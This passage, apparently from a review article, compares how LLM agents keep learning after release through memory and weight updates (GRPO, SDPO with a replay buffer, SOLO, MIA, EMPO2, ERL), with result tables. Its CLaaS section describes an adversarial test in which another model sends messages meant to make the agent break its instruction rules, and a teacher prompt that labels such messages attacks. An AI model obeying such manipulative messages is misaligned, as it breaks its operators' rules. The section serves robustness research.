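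An unstable teacher is a less likely cause, because Mirtaheri and colleagues used a slowly changing average of the student's past versions as the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found that training eventually diverged when the teacher was the latest version of the student, but not when it was such an average.

### Sixteen graded attempts and one live attempt

The agents in this study had much cleaner evidence than most deployed agents would have. GRPO compared 16 attempts at a time, each run in a fresh copy of the environment and scored by a grader. In the A and B example, using 16 attempts cut the share of updates in the wrong direction from 40% to about 14%. With only one attempt per task, GRPO wouldn't learn at all.

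Memory benefited from the extra attempts too. The frozen agent solves xarray issues on 13.4% of attempts, so one attempt at each of the 22 issues would give it about three successes to store. With 16 attempts at an issue of average difficulty, it would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The real share of issues with a success is lower because some issues are much harder than others. The grader also ensured that the stored attempts had passed. Allowing only one attempt per issue would weaken both methods, and these results don't show which it would weaken more.

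Removing either the memory or the adapter from an agent that uses both may also hurt its performance. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this on agents that had finished the tasks in one order. On xarray issues the agent had already seen, one such agent solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the memory. On AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. GRPO had trained the adapter with the memory in the prompt, so an operator who deletes a faulty memory may also make the remaining weights less useful.

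The memories didn't always stay useful in other environments either. Records from each of the other three environments improved the agent's results on xarray but lowered them on AppWorld.

### Learning from one attempt with a replay buffer

Fallah and colleagues did train on single attempts. In their test, Qwen3-8B has to follow several rules in its instructions while another model sends up to three messages intended to make it break one. A program checks each reply, and the other model uses the results to adapt its messages. Qwen3-8B goes through 100 such scenarios once, in five groups of 20.

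CLaaS (continual learning as a service) stores each reply and its result in a replay buffer. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, the system repeatedly draws a random batch of 32 and updates an adapter while the agent continues to work. With SDPO, an example can stay in the buffer for up to 50 updates. Each batch can mix replies from many scenarios, so the effects of luck in any one scenario partly average out.

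| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Final success on all groups | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ (policy gradient without a second network) | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

Fallah and colleagues emphasise that SDPO's final success rate was three times that of the in-context agent, and that it forgot half as much. The final rate includes scenarios the agent had trained on, but SDPO also did more than twice as well on groups it hadn't yet seen. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn something general from single attempts. The replay buffer contributed a lot: when examples could stay for only one update, SDPO's final success rate was 45.3%.

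The forgetting figures are less convincing. For each group, forgetting is the agent's best score at any checkpoint since it learned that group, minus its final score. The difference can't be negative, and random variation makes it positive even when the agent forgets nothing. If a frozen agent attempted 20 scenarios once at each checkpoint, with a 25% chance of success on each, it would appear to forget about 9 points. The real tests must be less noisy than that, since SDPO's figure is only 4.2, but some of the in-context agent's 8.9 points could still be chance, and that agent had learned almost nothing it could forget.

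### Why the two studies disagree

The in-context agent in CLaaS had a much weaker memory. The memory stored the opponent's messages, the verdicts and written feedback, but not the agent's own replies, so it contained no examples of good replies. Its prompt was also limited to 20,000 tokens, while Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed 75,776 tokens for complete attempts. Adding text to a prompt doesn't always help. In Wang and colleagues' household tasks, an agent with a summary in its prompt also did worse than one that didn't learn.

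The agents also had to learn different things. In xarray, it helps to know which file contains a function and how to run its tests, and a stored attempt can supply these facts exactly. In the CLaaS scenarios, the rules change each time, so the agent has few facts to reuse, but it can reuse the habit of following the rules regardless of what the user's messages say. A weight update can make such a habit more likely everywhere, which would be a drawback if the lesson were true only in one repository.

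This may also explain why SDPO did so well in one study and so badly in the other. After every failure in CLaaS, the teacher's prompt included a statement that the user's message was an attack and that the teacher's own instructions took priority. That lesson was correct in every scenario, so the model could safely learn it from a single attempt. On AppWorld, the prompt included another attempt that had succeeded at the same task or, if there was none, the number of requirements met and the first one missed. Details from either may be wrong for the next task.

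Neither team tested these explanations directly. They could do so by giving the CLaaS agent a memory of its own successful replies and by running the xarray stream with one attempt per issue.

### One attempt and no grader

Many deployed agents get only one attempt at a task and have no reliable grader. In *One Rollout Is All You Get*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested SOLO, a method for this setting, using two models that operate websites and phone apps by looking at the screen. The tasks in each stream appeared three times, in different orders, so the agents saw both related tasks and exact repeats.

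After each attempt, a judge model uses the screens and actions to decide whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, SOLO trains an adapter on that attempt. If it failed, two other models look for a smaller task that the first part of the attempt completed. If they find one, SOLO can train on that part alongside a recent success.

Unusually, the update doesn't treat the agent's actions as correct, which limits the effect of luck. At each position, it takes the model's K most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and trains towards the result. If three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and K is 2, the targets are 67%, 33% and zero, whichever option the agent chose. A lucky success with the second option therefore doesn't make that option the most probable. But SOLO mostly makes the agent more consistent, and can't directly teach it to prefer an action it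 had ranked lower.

SOLO beat the frozen agent by 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points in all six combinations of model and benchmark. On one set of web tasks, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 25.8%. Two memory methods changed the success rate on web tasks by between −1.4 and +1.9 points. On phone tasks with one of the models, a memory method did slightly better than SOLO, at 9.7% compared with 9.2%. Neither memory method put complete past attempts in the prompt, so these results don't contradict the large gains that approach produced on xarray and AppWorld.

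When a version of SOLO imitated the agent's exact actions, attempts grew longer with each round. By the third round, three-quarters of the attempts on one benchmark reached the step limit, even though the judge had approved the attempts used for training.

### Combining memory and weight updates

Three other systems use both routes but differ in what can still change after release. Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, keep updating part of the system's weights during deployment. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use written lessons to improve training before release:

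| System | Before deployment | During deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Intelligence Agent (MIA) | Trains a planner and an executor | Updates the planner's weights and the memory |
| EMPO<sup>2</sup> | Trains the weights with help from written tips | Keeps the weights frozen, with or without memory |
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) | Trains the weights with help from reflections and memory | Changes nothing |

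MIA answers questions that require searching for information. During deployment, a planner writes several search plans for each question and an executor carries them all out. A judge compares the answers with the correct one, and a GRPO step updates the planner. The memory stores a summary of the shortest successful attempt and of one failed attempt.

Qiao and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Averaged over seven benchmarks with images and four with text only, their results were:

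| Version | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or plan | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| Memory, read by the executor | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| Plan without memory | 47.2% | 44.6% |
| Memory, read by the planner | 48.2% | 45.3% |
| With one chance to revise the plan | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Planner trained before deployment | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Planner also trained during deployment | 53.6% | 53.5% |

Memory had little effect when the executor read it directly. Training during deployment added about 3 points, but it also let the system try several plans and choose which answer to return. Some of the gain may come from that choice, and no version made the choice without also updating the weights.

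The correct answers also gave MIA better feedback than most deployed agents get. In a version without them, other models judged the attempts. On one set of image questions, memory alone lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 28.5%, while memory with training during deployment raised it to 40.1%. On one set of text questions, memory alone raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.9%, and adding training raised it to 71.6%.

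In EMPO<sup>2</sup>, the model writes tips about past attempts and reads them during some of its training attempts. GRPO then updates the weights, sometimes with the tips removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to take the same actions without them. If following a tip leads to below-average results, the update makes those actions less likely, so a bad tip can affect an attempt without necessarily being trained into the weights.

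Liu and colleagues tested the model trained with EMPO<sup>2</sup>, without tips, on new variants of 18 kinds of ScienceWorld task. It scored 75.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 33.2 for GRPO and 17.1 for Reflexion. EMPO<sup>2</sup> also rewards the agent for reaching new states, so the tips may not account for the whole gain. However, when they removed either of the two ways of training on attempts made with tips, the agent learned less well on both tasks they checked.

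The team then froze the weights and let the agent collect tips on different kinds of task. Across three changes in task type, its scores rose by an average of 136% within ten steps. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO adapted less reliably, and in some cases did worse than the original model. The results, which Liu and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that training before release can make an agent better at using memory later.

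In ERL, the model attempts a task, reads the feedback, writes a reflection and tries again. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection. The model also learns to imitate successful second attempts without seeing the reflection. During training, a memory keeps reflections that led to good results. The final rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
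|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Reflection mattered much more than keeping reflections for later tasks. Without reflection, the model still reads its first attempt, tries again, and imitates the second attempt if it succeeds. This alone raised Qwen3-4B's reward on Sokoban from 0.06 to 0.59, so the second attempt and the imitation accounted for much of the gain there.

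With Olmo3-7B on Sokoban, removing the memory raised the reward from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that inaccurate early reflections may have stayed in memory and made it harder for the model to recover. The difference is small, so it could be due to chance. If their explanation is right, deleting the memory after training wouldn't undo the damage, because the attempts that the memory influenced would already have changed the weights.
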